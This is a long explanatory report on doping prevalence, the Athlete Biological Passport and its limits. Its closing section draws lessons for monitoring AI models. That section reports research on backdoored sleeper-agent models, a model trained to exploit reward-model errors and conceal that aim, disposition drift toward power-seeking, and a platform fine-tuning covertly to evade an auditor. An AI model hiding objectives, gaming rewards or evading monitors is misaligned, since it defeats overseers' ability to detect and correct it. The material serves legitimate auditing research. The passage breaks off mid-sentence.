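People often say that 1 to 2% of samples test positive, but recent figures are slightly lower. WADA (2020) reported 1.42% for 2018. A WADA release later in 2020 gave 1.05% for 2018 and 0.97% for 2019, using a smaller total number of samples. The French anti-doping agency's *Activity Report 2024* (AFLD, 2025) cites a worldwide figure of 0.77% for 2022 and reports 0.75% for the agency's own tests in 2024.

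With hundreds of thousands of samples, the random error in these percentages is only a few hundredths of a point. The percentages measure how often laboratories find a banned substance. Using them to estimate how many athletes dope introduces larger errors, because one athlete may give many samples, and a doped athlete can pass if the drug has left the body or no test exists for it. The percentages could also overstate deliberate doping. *Would relaxation of the anti-doping rule lead to Red Queen effects?* (Kayser and de Block, 2020) cites an estimate that up to 40% of athletes who test positive may not have meant to dope. Kayser and de Block nevertheless believe that the true prevalence may be ten times the official rate or more.

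#### Anonymous surveys

The highest estimates come from surveys that use randomized response, a method that lets people admit to something without revealing it to the interviewer. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes the original version. Each athlete secretly rolls a die, which determines whether they respond to "I have used doping substances" or "I have never used doping substances". The interviewer hears only "true" or "not true" and doesn't know which statement the athlete is responding to.

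Let p be the chance of getting the first statement and d the share of athletes who have doped. The share who answer "true" should be

t = p·d + (1 − p)(1 − d)

which gives

d = (t + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If five of the six numbers on the die lead to the first statement and 30% of athletes answer "true", an estimated 20% have doped. Protecting athletes' privacy this way increases the margin of error, which in this example is about 1.7 times that of a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

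The formula also assumes that people follow the instructions. Someone who answers at random has a 50% chance of saying "true", which pulls the estimate toward 50%. Athletes who dope but deny it usually pull the estimate down. The stated margin of error covers neither effect.

Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, using a form of randomized response. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships in athletics and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (Chlebowska, Michalak and colleagues, 2026). Allowing for sampling error, the two estimates range from about 39% to 62%. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the official drug tests at these events, respectively, were positive.

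Other surveys have produced much lower figures. Among 1,398 American athletes subject to testing, the estimate for doping of any kind was 6.5 to 9.2%, and 0.6% reported manipulating their blood. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* warns that athletes probably underreported their doping. The surveys covered different populations and used different methods, so they don't necessarily contradict one another, but applying one figure to all elite sport would be risky.

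#### Blood profiles

In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) used blood from every competitor at the 2011 and 2013 World Championships. They calculated a score for each athlete from seven blood measurements. They compared the scores of endurance athletes with two simulated distributions, one for a population where nobody doped and one for a population where everybody took small doses of EPO.

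The estimate depends on where the observed distribution lies between the two. When the cumulative curves don't cross, the calculation reduces to averages:

prevalence = (observed average − clean average) / (doped average − clean average)

If the observed average is 15% of the way from the clean average to the doped one, the estimate is that 15% of athletes doped. This method has the same weakness as the UCI's averages, because a small harmless change in everyone's blood would look like heavy doping by a few. Faiss and colleagues therefore adjusted for sex, age, time of day, altitude and other influences. But they didn't know how much time the athletes had spent at altitude before the 2011 event, so they had to assume it.

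An estimated 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 (95% confidence interval 14 to 22%) and 15% in 2013 (12 to 19%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Estimates for single countries are much less certain. One country with 19 endurance athletes had an estimate of 89% in 2011, with an interval of 63 to 114%, although a true prevalence can't exceed 100%. The intervals don't account for errors in the assumptions or in the handling of samples. Moscow's anti-doping laboratory analyzed the 2013 blood, and investigators later found that the Russian state had organized doping during this period.

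The figures for the 2011 World Championships differ widely: 0.5% from drug tests, 18% from blood profiles and 43.6% from the survey. The blood profiles cover only blood doping in endurance events, whereas the survey asked competitors in all events about any banned substance or method over a whole year. Some athletes may also have mistaken permitted medicines for doping. The true prevalence is uncertain, but even the low end of the blood-profile estimate is far above the rate of positive tests, so the tests probably missed most of the doping at this event.

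### Did the tests fail?

A test can reduce doping without catching many athletes. Equey, Broséus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trends in the Detection of Erythropoietin Receptor Agonists (ERAs) in Anti-Doping* that athletes who take less of a drug, use it for a shorter time or stop earlier before a race should gain less from it. Equey and colleagues, who work for WADA, regard this smaller gain as a success for testing, along with athletes' decisions not to dope at all.

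That seems right, although the remaining benefit can be considerable. Lewis and colleagues cite studies in which small doses of EPO and small transfusions improved performance. A small illegal advantage may be enough to win a close race.

Some evidence suggests that particular tests changed what athletes did. One cyclist in the UCI's records never failed a drug test but once had to stop racing because of abnormal blood values, which afterward dropped to the normal range. Darbepoetin, a longer-acting relative of EPO, also became less attractive to athletes because laboratories could detect it more easily and for longer. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, the laboratory secretly introduced a test for it, and three prominent cross-country skiers tested positive. The skiers couldn't adapt to a test they didn't know about, but a laboratory can surprise athletes with a particular test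 only once.

The broadest evidence for deterrence comes from WADA's records for 2016 to 2023. Equey and colleagues examined about 390,000 testing sessions in which laboratories looked for EPO or similar drugs. They found 522 positive cases (0.13%), 43% of them in the athlete's first recorded sample. The rate of positive cases fell as athletes gave more samples.

| Athlete's sample in the records | Share positive for EPO or similar drugs |
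|---|---|
| First | 0.31% |
| Second | 0.20% |
| Third | 0.14% |
| Tenth | 0.06% |
| After the fiftieth | 0.01% |

The drop from the first to the second sample may well occur because athletes who have just been tested decide that the risk of another test is too high. Some of it could also occur because athletes who test positive leave the sport. For this to explain the whole drop, the first test would have to catch about a third of all EPO users, which is unlikely because the drug is detectable for only a short time.

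A more plausible alternative is that different kinds of athletes give different numbers of samples. Athletes over 40 had the highest positive rate, 0.70%, and many of them may be amateurs who give one or two samples. Athletes with more than 50 samples are mostly established professionals, who have better advice and more to lose. The positive rate could therefore be lower among athletes with more samples even if no individual athlete changed their behavior.

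Equey and colleagues also acknowledge that athletes may have switched to smaller doses, different timing or other substances. Deterrence and better evasion would both lower the positive rate, so researchers can't use the rate alone to tell which occurred. A rising rate is also ambiguous. From 2015 to 2024, positive results for these drugs rose from 46 to 149 a year, and from about 0.13% to 0.22% of analyses. More athletes may have been using the drugs, or laboratories may have become better at finding them and officials better at choosing whom to test. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how doping changed among the same athletes over time.

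## How does the Athlete Biological Passport work, and has it proved more durable?

The Athlete Biological Passport relies on the effects of doping on an athlete's blood. Small doses of EPO and transfusions of an athlete's own blood can escape direct tests, but both add red cells. Officials repeatedly take an athlete's blood, record a few measurements and look for changes that training, travel or illness can't easily explain. An athlete who switches to a new drug still has to change the blood to benefit from it, so the passport should be harder to get around than a test for one substance.

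Scientists proposed the passport in the early 2000s, partly because they were disappointed with fixed limits such as cycling's 50% hematocrit rule. *Hematologic passport for athletes competing in endurance sports* (Malcovati, Pascutto and Cazzola, 2003) said that such limits had "essentially failed" to deter blood doping. It studied 923 professional football players to see whether each athlete could have a personal range instead. At the 2006 Winter Olympics in Turin, fixed limits kept several athletes from starting, and WADA then asked a group of scientists and sports officials to examine the passport, according to Zorzoli's *Biological passport parameters* (2011). The UCI started the first large program in 2008, with more than 800 riders a year. Since 2009, the World Anti-Doping Code has allowed sports bodies to ban an athlete for an abnormal profile, even if no laboratory has found a banned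 substance.

### What the blood module measures

The blood module records more than a dozen values, but the software assesses an athlete mainly on two, hemoglobin concentration and the OFF-hr score. The score, H − 60√R, is the index of hemoglobin (H) and reticulocytes (R) that the UCI had already used with a fixed limit. These made-up values, with hemoglobin in grams per liter, show how the score might change during and after a course of EPO.

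| Stage | Hemoglobin | Reticulocytes | OFF-hr score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before EPO | 145 | 1.0% | 85 |
| While taking EPO | 152 | 2.25% | 62 |
| After stopping | 158 | 0.36% | 122 |

The score falls during the course because reticulocytes increase, even though hemoglobin has begun to rise. After the athlete stops, hemoglobin stays high for weeks while reticulocytes become scarce, and both changes raise the score. A transfusion has a similar late effect.

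The late rise is useful because a urine test would probably find nothing by then. In *A third generation approach to detect erythropoietin abuse in athletes*, Sharpe, Ashenden and Schumacher analyzed two trials in which volunteers took EPO or a placebo. Hemoglobin quickly became less informative after the injections ended, but the OFF-hr score revealed more of the users in the following weeks.

### Setting limits for one athlete

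WADA's software starts with a range based on the population and gives more weight to the athlete's own results as they accumulate. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose that men in a sport have an average hemoglobin of μ = 150, that their personal averages differ with a standard deviation of B = 10, and that one man's readings vary around his own average with a standard deviation of W = 5.

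Before the first sample, both kinds of variation make the reading uncertain. The combined standard deviation is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2, and a range that should contain 99% of readings is

150 ± 2.58 × 11.2 = 121 to 179

After n samples with an average of x, the best estimate of the man's personal average is a weighted mean of his results and the population's:

m = (μ/B² + n·x/W²) / (1/B² + n/W²)

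The range for his next reading is

m ± 2.58 × √(W² + 1/(1/B² + n/W²))

The first term under the root is his natural day-to-day variation, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about his average. If five samples average 142, m is 142.4 and the range is 128 to 156.

| Samples so far, averaging 142 | 99% range for the next one | Is 160 abnormal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121–179 | No |
| 1 | 126–161 | No |
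| 5 | 128–156 | Yes |
| 20 | 129–155 | Yes |

About 19% of first readings in the population would be 160 or higher. Given this man's five samples, fewer than one in 1,000 of his further readings should be that high. The expected range narrows most over the first few samples. After that, its width depends almost entirely on natural variation, which more testing can't reduce.

The choice of W can therefore affect whether a reading passes. Sharpe and colleagues estimated W from four groups of male athletes and used the largest estimate, about 6.3, to protect clean athletes whose blood varies more than usual. If W were 6.3 in the example, the range after five samples would extend to just above 160, and the same reading would pass.

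The calculation also assumes that the early samples are clean. Suppose the man's natural average is 142, but steady doping has kept it at 152 since before his first test. After five samples, his range is 138 to 166, with his doped level near the middle, because the software has no clean results to compare it with. Sharpe and colleagues point out that an athlete who doped during the baseline period might later show a suspicious drop, but in this example even a return to 142 would be within the range. Individual limits detect changes well but are poor at detecting a constant level, which can be checked only against the much wider population range.

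### From a flagged value to a ban

The software flags a reading outside the athlete's 99% range, or a series of readings that natural variation should produce no more than once in 1,000 cases. Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues describe these rules in *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* (2021). A flag alone can't prove doping. If each clean sample has a 1% chance of a false alarm on one marker, a clean athlete who gives 15 samples has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. By the end of 2010, more than 60% of the UCI's riders had given more than 15 samples.

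The chance that a flagged sample comes from a doped athlete also depends on how common doping is. Suppose the software flags 1% of clean samples and 25% of samples from doped athletes. If 15% of all samples come from doped athletes, about 82% of flagged samples do too. If only 1% of all samples come from doped athletes, the figure is about 20%, so most flags are false alarms.

So experts then review the results. Zorzoli lists three questions for them: how likely the results would be in a healthy athlete, in an athlete with a medical condition, and in an athlete who had doped. The software estimates only the first likelihood. A result that would be rare in a clean athlete is weak evidence of doping if it would be just as rare in a doped one, so the experts have to describe a plausible course of doping that fits the values.

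Goldschmidt's *Demystifying the Athlete Biological Passport* describes how a profile can lead to a doping charge. First, one expert reviews the profile without knowing the athlete's name. If it looks like doping, two more experts join, and they can ask for information such as the athlete's travel and competition schedule. If all three consider doping likely, the athlete receives the documents and can offer an explanation. The experts then review the profile again, and the sports body brings a charge only if they still agree. A tribunal must be "comfortably satisfied" that the athlete doped, a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

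The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal* (2026) shows these steps in the case of Hillary Chepkwony, a Kenyan distance runner who gave 17 passport samples between September 2022 and January 2025. Two samples, taken five days apart in August 2024, contained unusually few reticulocytes. Hemoglobin was within his range both times, but the second sample's OFF-hr score was too high. The experts thought the pattern fitted the period after a course of EPO begun in late July or early August.

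Chepkwony denied doping. His defense argued mainly that the samples were unreliable, because one had spent 16.5 hours below 2°C in transit and a private blood test on the same day as the other had given different results. WADA's rules forbid freezing and measure the condition of a sample with a formula:

blood stability score = 3 × average temperature in °C + hours from collection to analysis

The score must stay below 85. The chilled sample scored 64 and never froze, so the tribunal accepted it. Officials had excluded an earlier sample because the temperature fell below zero during transport. The private test had not measured reticulocytes, so it couldn't contradict the most important finding.

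In May 2026, about 20 months after the abnormal samples, the tribunal banned Chepkwony for four years, with a right of appeal. He had stopped competing in July 2025, but the rules did not let the tribunal count the ban from then, and the tribunal said this was unfair.

#### The dispute over Simona Halep's profile

Simona Halep, a former world number one in tennis, faced two doping charges. Her urine sample from the 2022 US Open contained roxadustat, a banned anemia drug that increases red cell production, and the sport's integrity agency also alleged doping based on her passport. She blamed the roxadustat on a contaminated supplement. According to Goldschmidt, the first tribunal considered 51 valid blood samples and heard four experts for each side, some with directly opposed opinions.

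Halep argued that her values had always been within her normal range and that blood loss during surgery and a break from training could explain the changes. The agency's three reviewers had a "high degree of confidence" that the changes had no innocent explanation. In September 2023 the tribunal found both charges proved and banned her for four years.

In March 2024 the Court of Arbitration for Sport reduced the ban to nine months, which had already passed. It found that the roxadustat had probably come from a contaminated supplement but that Halep was partly at fault. It dismissed the passport charge because the evidence did not meet the required standard.

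The Chepkwony decision describes some of the court's reasoning. The court rejected the argument that cold transport had spoiled one of Halep's samples, but it accepted that a private blood test can count if it is reliable, and it found specific reasons to rely on hers. The appeal shows that unanimous experts and a long record don't settle a case. When a urine sample contains a banned substance, the two sides usually argue about how it got there, but in a passport case they can agree on every number and still disagree about what caused the pattern.

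However, courts have often accepted passport evidence. By the end of 2010, the UCI had opened nine cases based on profiles. Four riders accepted national bans without appealing, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld or imposed bans on four more, overturning acquittals in two of those cases.

### Did blood doping become less common?

The best-known evidence comes from the UCI. From 2001 to 2007, about 10% of riders' samples had reticulocytes below 0.4% or above 2.0%. After the passport began, the share dropped to 2 to 3%, and from 2009 the most extreme values, below 0.2% or above 2.4%, disappeared. Zorzoli, who worked for the UCI, calls this a strong deterrent effect. The drop is more impressive because the UCI had also begun taking samples outside competitions, when Zorzoli says doping is more likely.

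The figures show a change in professional cycling, and its timing suggests that the passport contributed. But the UCI had no comparable group of riders without passports. At about the same time, laboratories also introduced a blood test for a long-acting EPO drug, and stricter sample-handling rules may have removed some falsely extreme readings. Riders can also dope in ways that change the blood less and leave their reticulocytes normal. The drop is therefore better evidence that extreme manipulation became rare than that most dopers stopped doping.

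A second comparison comes from athletics, which adopted the passport in 2011. Faiss and colleagues expected blood doping to be less common at the 2013 World Championships than at those of 2011, but their estimates fell only from 18% to 15% of endurance athletes, too small a drop to confirm this. Given the published margins of error, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The estimate fell from 22% to 12% among women and rose from 15% to 17% among men, but neither change was statistically significant.

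The averages combine very different results from individual countries. In one country, the estimate fell from 74% to 9%, and in another, from 89% to 25%. In a third, it rose from zero to 27%. The passport applied to all of them, so it can explain the differences only in combination with local factors, such as how often each country tested its athletes. Two years may also have been too short for a new program to build up individual records. The overall result isn't evidence that the passport failed, but it doesn't show the sharp drop that cycling's figures might lead us to expect.

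#### Choosing whom to test

The passport also helps officials decide when to look for a particular drug. When a rider's profile is suspicious, they can order a urine test soon afterward or have the laboratory run further tests on the same sample. By early 2011, this targeting had led to positive tests for EPO or similar drugs in more than 20 riders in the UCI's program. In one case, a suspicious profile led officials to have an old urine sample retested, and this time it was positive.

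These positives are some of the best evidence that the profiles pick out real doping, because a different kind of test confirmed the suspicion. Experts saw possible doping in only a few dozen of the UCI's first 1,000 or so profiles, and ordinary tests later caught many of those riders. The confirmation isn't fully independent, since suspicious riders were tested more often, and nobody reported how many positives the same number of random tests would have produced.

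Goldschmidt cites a textbook figure showing that positive tests for EPO rose by 300% after the passport began. Better targeting probably explains some of the increase, but laboratories also improved at detecting the drug.

Bans based on profiles alone are less common. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts more than 180 rule violations between the program's launch and 2022, or about 15 a year. According to Astolfi and colleagues, the program collects more than 30,000 blood samples annually. The low number of violations could mean that few athletes still manipulate their blood, that most who do stay within their limits, or that experts and lawyers pursue only the clearest cases.

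Teams may deter doping in a way these counts don't measure. According to Zorzoli, cycling teams began asking riders for their profiles before signing them, and some refused to hire riders whose profiles looked abnormal.

### What controlled trials found

Researchers who give volunteers EPO know who has doped, so they can measure directly how many users the passport detects. Sharpe and colleagues did this in two trials before the program existed. One trial gave 28 men higher doses of EPO, and the other gave nine men lower doses intended to keep their hematocrit only moderately raised. The table gives the share of these men's readings that exceeded each limit.

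| Limit | Higher doses | Lower doses |
|---|---|---|
| Hematocrit above 50% | 56% | 13% |
| Fixed limit for the OFF-hr score | 29% | 1.5% |
| Individual limits, strict | 53% | 24% |
| Individual limits, for suspicion only | 82% | 50% |

With higher doses, the old hematocrit rule did about as well as the strict individual limits, but it flagged 4.5% of readings from men on placebo, while the strict limits flagged none. With lower doses, the individual limits did clearly better. The strict ones still missed three quarters of the readings, although eight of the nine men exceeded them at least once. The researchers took each man's baseline before the injections or within three days of the first one, which avoided the problem of a doped baseline.

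A later trial, *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019), came closer to the real program. For eight weeks, 48 trained cyclists received weekly injections of EPO or a placebo. Neither the cyclists nor the laboratory knew who had received EPO. Two reviewers from an official passport unit then judged profiles built from up to seven blood samples per cyclist. Each identified 21 of 23 EPO users (91%) as suspicious or positive. One reviewer also suspected one of the 24 cyclists on placebo, and the other suspected none.

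The two main urine tests detected EPO in 64% and 59% of the users' samples. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 91%, because the reviewers judged a whole profile and the laboratory judged one sample at a time. The comparison still shows the benefit of testing for a lasting effect, since one urine test detected nearly every user three to six days after an injection but fewer than a third after 11 days.

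Because the study included only 23 users, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. Heuberger and colleagues also expect the passport to perform worse in practice, where athletes may take less EPO and officials don't know when they took it. WADA did not provide its software for the study, so the researchers built their own version.

#### Smaller doses

*Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (2011) reports the most discouraging result. Ten volunteers received small, regular doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks, and the passport software flagged none of them during that time. The researchers concluded that athletes could use EPO without abnormal changes in the values the passport monitored.

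*EPO and the athlete biological passport* (2022) detected more doping. Twelve recreational athletes took a course of EPO at ordinary doses and, after a break, a course at much smaller doses. The software flagged 49% of samples taken during the first course and in the days after it, 24% of those taken during and after the second, and only one sample from the placebo group. But some of the later flags may have been a delayed effect of the larger doses, because the same people took both courses.

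If each sample had an independent 24% chance of being flagged, five samples would reveal about 75% of users. The chances are probably not independent, though, because an athlete whose blood responds weakly to EPO will tend to pass every time. In Heuberger's trial, both reviewers cleared the same user, whose values varied about as much as those of someone on placebo.

The trials also measured different things. The 2011 study counted only automatic flags, while Heuberger's reviewers looked at whole profiles and could find a pattern suspicious even when each value was within its limits. That may explain part of the gap between 0% and 91%, but the doses differed too. No trial has compared software and reviewers across a full range of doses with realistic, irregular testing.

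Together, the trials suggest that the passport has held up better than fixed limits and single-drug tests, mainly because it restricts how far athletes can change their blood by any method. Athletes have adapted to these restrictions by moving to smaller doses, to which the passport is least sensitive. They did the same after the urine test for EPO was introduced.

### Altitude, training and plasma

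WADA could catch more small changes by narrowing the limits, but the blood of clean athletes also changes. Altitude is the largest complication, because an athlete at a mountain training camp produces more natural EPO and can show changes like those of someone injecting EPO.

Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè compared the two in *Altitude and Erythropoietin* (2022), a review of 43 studies. To put different training camps on one scale, they used

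altitude dose = altitude in meters / 1,000 × hours spent there

Hemoglobin rose more at higher doses, with a correlation of 0.78. On average, injected EPO changed hemoglobin and reticulocytes 1.7 times as much as altitude did, but the effects of very small injections were hard to tell apart from those of altitude. Three of the altitude studies reported abnormal passport markers, at rates from 31% to 64%. Officials therefore ask athletes about recent time at altitude, and experts can check the answers against travel records.

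Hemoglobin concentration can rise at altitude even before the body makes new red cells. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, shrinks by about 6% during the first day at 2,500 meters, so the same red cells are in less liquid. Concentration alone can't distinguish a change in red cells from a change in plasma. Total hemoglobin mass would be a better marker, and EPO raised it about four times as much as altitude did. But the athlete has to breathe a small amount of carbon monoxide for the measurement, which would be hard to require in routine tests.

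Hard training has the opposite effect on concentration. Astolfi and colleagues took monthly blood samples from ten elite male cyclists for a year. The more a cyclist had trained in the previous five days, the lower his hemoglobin concentration tended to be, probably because plasma had increased. Training over the previous six weeks made no clear difference. Every value stayed within the cyclist's individual limits, even for one who had spent 27 days at about 2,750 meters and another who had slept in a low-oxygen tent for 36 nights. That is reassuring, but with so few samples, a 1% false alarm rate would produce only one or two flags per marker.

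Rest before a competition can also affect blood values. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* cites one study in which eight runners' reticulocytes rose by 44% when they cut back their training, and another that found no change in runners.

#### False alarms in elite skiers

*Yearly intrasubject variability of hematological biomarkers in elite athletes*, a study of cross-country skiers, gives more reason for concern. Krumm, Lundby and colleagues took monthly samples from 20 elite skiers and 20 moderately trained students for a year and entered the results in a training version of WADA's software. The software produced ten flags for the skiers and two for the students. Hemoglobin alone was outside the limits in 6 of the skiers' 168 samples (3.6%) and 2 of the students' 241 (0.8%). If none of the skiers doped, their false alarm rate was higher than the software's nominal 1%,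 but the study was small, so the true rate is uncertain.

Krumm and colleagues then tried to correct for changes in plasma. They measured eight substances whose concentrations fall when plasma increases, used them to estimate plasma volume, and adjusted each athlete's limits. The correction explained six of the 12 flags but created 19 new ones, 18 of them for skiers. In the skiers, the kind of athlete the passport is meant to monitor, the plasma estimates agreed only weakly with direct measurements (a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.56 in the students).

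Given these findings, smaller doses are hard to detect just by adjusting the statistics. Narrower limits would flag more doping, but also more changes caused by altitude camps, rest periods and hard training weeks, and experts would have to tell them apart. Markers that respond to doping but not to these other conditions would help more.

### The passport in 2026

The program now covers more than blood doping. The International Testing Agency's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) lists three modules:

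- The blood module looks for signs of EPO use and transfusions.
- The steroid module uses urine and blood to find steroid abuse. It can also reveal that an athlete has substituted someone else's urine, because the steroid profile suddenly changes.
- The endocrine module looks for the effects of human growth hormone in blood.

The steroid module dates from 2014. WADA announced the endocrine module for August 2023, together with steroid markers measured in blood.

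Testing has also become a little easier to organize. Since April 2026, athletes have had to wait only 60 minutes after exercise, instead of 120, before giving a passport blood sample, according to *Waiting period for blood samples reduced to 60 minutes* (2026), a notice from NADA, the German anti-doping agency. WADA's 2027 testing standard adds a chapter on how to run a passport program.

The core of the blood module has changed much less. In early 2024, Krumm and colleagues still described hemoglobin and the OFF-hr score as its primary markers, the same two that WADA's working group had recommended before the program began. Researchers have looked for markers that respond to small doses. For example, Wang, Durussel and colleagues studied changes in gene activity in blood in *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration*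 (2017). A new marker would need the same checks as the old ones, including tests of how much it varies in clean elite athletes at altitude and during hard training.

WADA also has to decide how much athletes should know about their own profiles. When Goldschmidt wrote in 2024, athletes could see their blood results for data privacy reasons, but not their steroid results. Critics argue that immediate access weakens the program because athletes who dope can monitor the same record that officials do. But athletes also need the data to defend themselves, as Halep and Chepkwony tried to do. Releasing it after a delay might make it less useful to dopers while still letting athletes prepare a defense.

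## What does the doping comparison teach about monitoring AI models?

Testers in both sport and AI development can look only for what they know about, and a clean result can mislead them. The research described so far does not compare the two fields, so the comparison below and the lessons drawn from it are inferences.

| Sport | AI development |
|---|---|
| Athlete | Model |
| Banned substance or method | Unwanted behavior |
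| Laboratory test for one substance | Red-team prompt |
| Ban | Training update |
| Record of an athlete's blood over time | Record of a model's behavior or internal state across versions |

The closest parallel between doping tests and AI monitoring is that results can improve faster than the underlying problem. Cycling officials who watched only for high reticulocyte values would have thought doping was nearly over, and developers who watched only the blackmail scenarios would have drawn a similar conclusion about unwanted behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

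### Where the comparison breaks down

Athletes choose to switch from EPO to transfusions, but training can narrow the trigger for a model's unwanted behavior without anyone intending it. The secret darbepoetin test in Salt Lake City caught skiers because they couldn't prepare for it. A secret test of a model loses this advantage if developers penalize the model's failures on it, because training then fits the weights to the test even if the model has no information about it. Keeping the prompts private is useful only if the developers also keep the results out of training.

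Evasion is sometimes a deliberate choice, made by a company rather than a model. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) considers a platform that charges by the word fragment and could earn more by fine-tuning its model to give needlessly long answers. To escape detection, the platform would keep the change small, much as an athlete microdoses. The paper simulates an auditor who knows the original model and the platform's incentive but not the exact change. The auditor's test wrongly flagged honest platforms in 1 to 6% of trials, compared with 8 to 20% for a rival method.

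A ban also works differently from a training update, because it takes one athlete out of competition and deters others. A training update has no such deterrent effect. It changes the model, and its benefit depends on how far the correction spreads to inputs the red team never tried. But an update can remove the unwanted tendency, while an athlete who returns from a ban may have the same reasons to dope as before.

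The most serious difference between doping and hidden model behavior is in the markers available to measure. Blood doping works by adding red cells that carry extra oxygen, and the passport can detect it because of those same cells. An athlete who wants a smaller effect on the blood therefore usually has to accept a smaller benefit. Hidden behavior in a model has no known link of this kind to a measurable marker. A backdoor has to be somewhere in the weights, but it may leave every answer unchanged until its trigger appears, and developers don't know in advance which measurement would detect it.

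Developers do have some advantages over anti-doping officials. They can question a model thousands of times, restore an earlier version, or train a twin that differs in only one respect. So a baseline for a model could take several forms:

- a fixed, private set of prompts, which developers run on every release and every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training)
- a comparison of internal states between versions
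- continuous sampling of real use

Developers already do some of this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section comparing models' internals, and Anthropic also automatically monitored its own use of Claude Opus 4.8.

### Asking every version the same questions

A set of fixed questions is the simplest baseline. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested one with known doses, much as researchers test the passport. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Each version then answered 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take more resources or access than its task required.

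The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers. Drift is the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far the model's activations moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful version.

| Harmful share of training data | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Internal shift |
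|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

A developer who asked the questions only with reasoning on would have seen almost no change up to a harmful share of 75%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. Nobody had trained the model to hide the change, and Kaplan found little sign of bad intentions in the written reasoning. Even 256-word fragments of reasoning, often unfinished, hid about four fifths of the drift at the 75% share. Kaplan did not test a model that conceals a change on purpose.

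The internal measurement registered the change much earlier, but it also responded to harmless training. Training on correct medical advice alone moved it about twice as far as the harmful content that was then added. Altitude causes a similar problem for the passport. Kaplan's solution is to compare each version of the model with a matched version trained on harmless data.

Small changes are also hard to measure. With 30 questions, Kaplan could reliably detect drifts of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. A tester would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

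A model's answers can change even when its weights do not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from a Claude model in June and August. Anthropic describes the model's weights and configuration as fixed, but it reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs in August, under the closest settings available. One component of its bias halved while another stayed the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change.

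Fixed questions also can't reveal a backdoor if its trigger is absent. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, report 92.5% accuracy with a method that relies partly on simple factual questions, such as the capital of France. But they themselves added the sleeper agent's known trigger to half of the prompts. They also used only 40 responses, and their published counts don't match their percentages.

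### Comparing a model with its twin

Kaplan's matched versions are a kind of twin study. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game based on the same idea. In each of six rounds, a red team prepared two similar models, one with a flaw that hardly affected its ordinary performance. A blue team had to identify the flawed one, sometimes with hints.

| Flaw | Blue team's best result |
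|---|---|
| Image classifier labels any picture with a red triangle as a truck | Chose the right model 82% of the time, or 100% with a hint about trucks |
| Image classifier is easily fooled by small changes to pictures | Chose the right model every time |
| Language model has secret instructions and private user data | Recovered the full instructions with a prompting trick |
| Language model claims that incurable diseases can be cured | Noticed happier endings in stories about cancer patients, after a hint |
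| Language model promotes a laundry brand | Noticed invented companies named after the brand |
| Language model has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | Noticed the gap after a strong hint |

The best method for the image classifiers was to make small, calculated changes to pictures and compare the two models' errors. This method identified the flawed model but could not reconstruct the red triangle. Comparing the classifiers' internal features gave the right answer for 9 of 15 pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time. Internal comparisons of the language models produced weak evidence or none.

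In the medical round, the red team also accidentally revealed which model it had altered by leaving the added fine-tuning weights attached. The game was small, and the rounds differed too much to support a general success rate. But the game suggests that having a twin is not enough when the blue team doesn't know what kind of difference to look for. The red team kept the flaws from showing up in ordinary tests, but it did not start with a flaw that testers had found and then train it away.

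### Models trained to keep a secret

Other researchers have audited models that training had made more secretive. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a red team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 fictional errors in reward models, the automatic graders used in training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The red team trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the other five, which suggested a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The red team also trained the model never to admit this aim.

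Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the problem, and the only team that failed was the one without access to the training data. The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It searched the model's internal features for signs of worrying behavior, which led it to training documents about the fictional errors. A simple search of the training data for the same idea found those documents just as well.

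The closest parallel in sport may be the transfusion calendars that police seized in Operación Puerto, because in both cases investigators succeeded by finding records of what had been done. But Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the results of four teams, and a real flaw may not have a small set of documents that explains it.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, tried to uncover the same 52 beliefs in an open copy of the experiment, using a comparison between versions. A model gives every possible next word fragment v a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For a text x, they calculated

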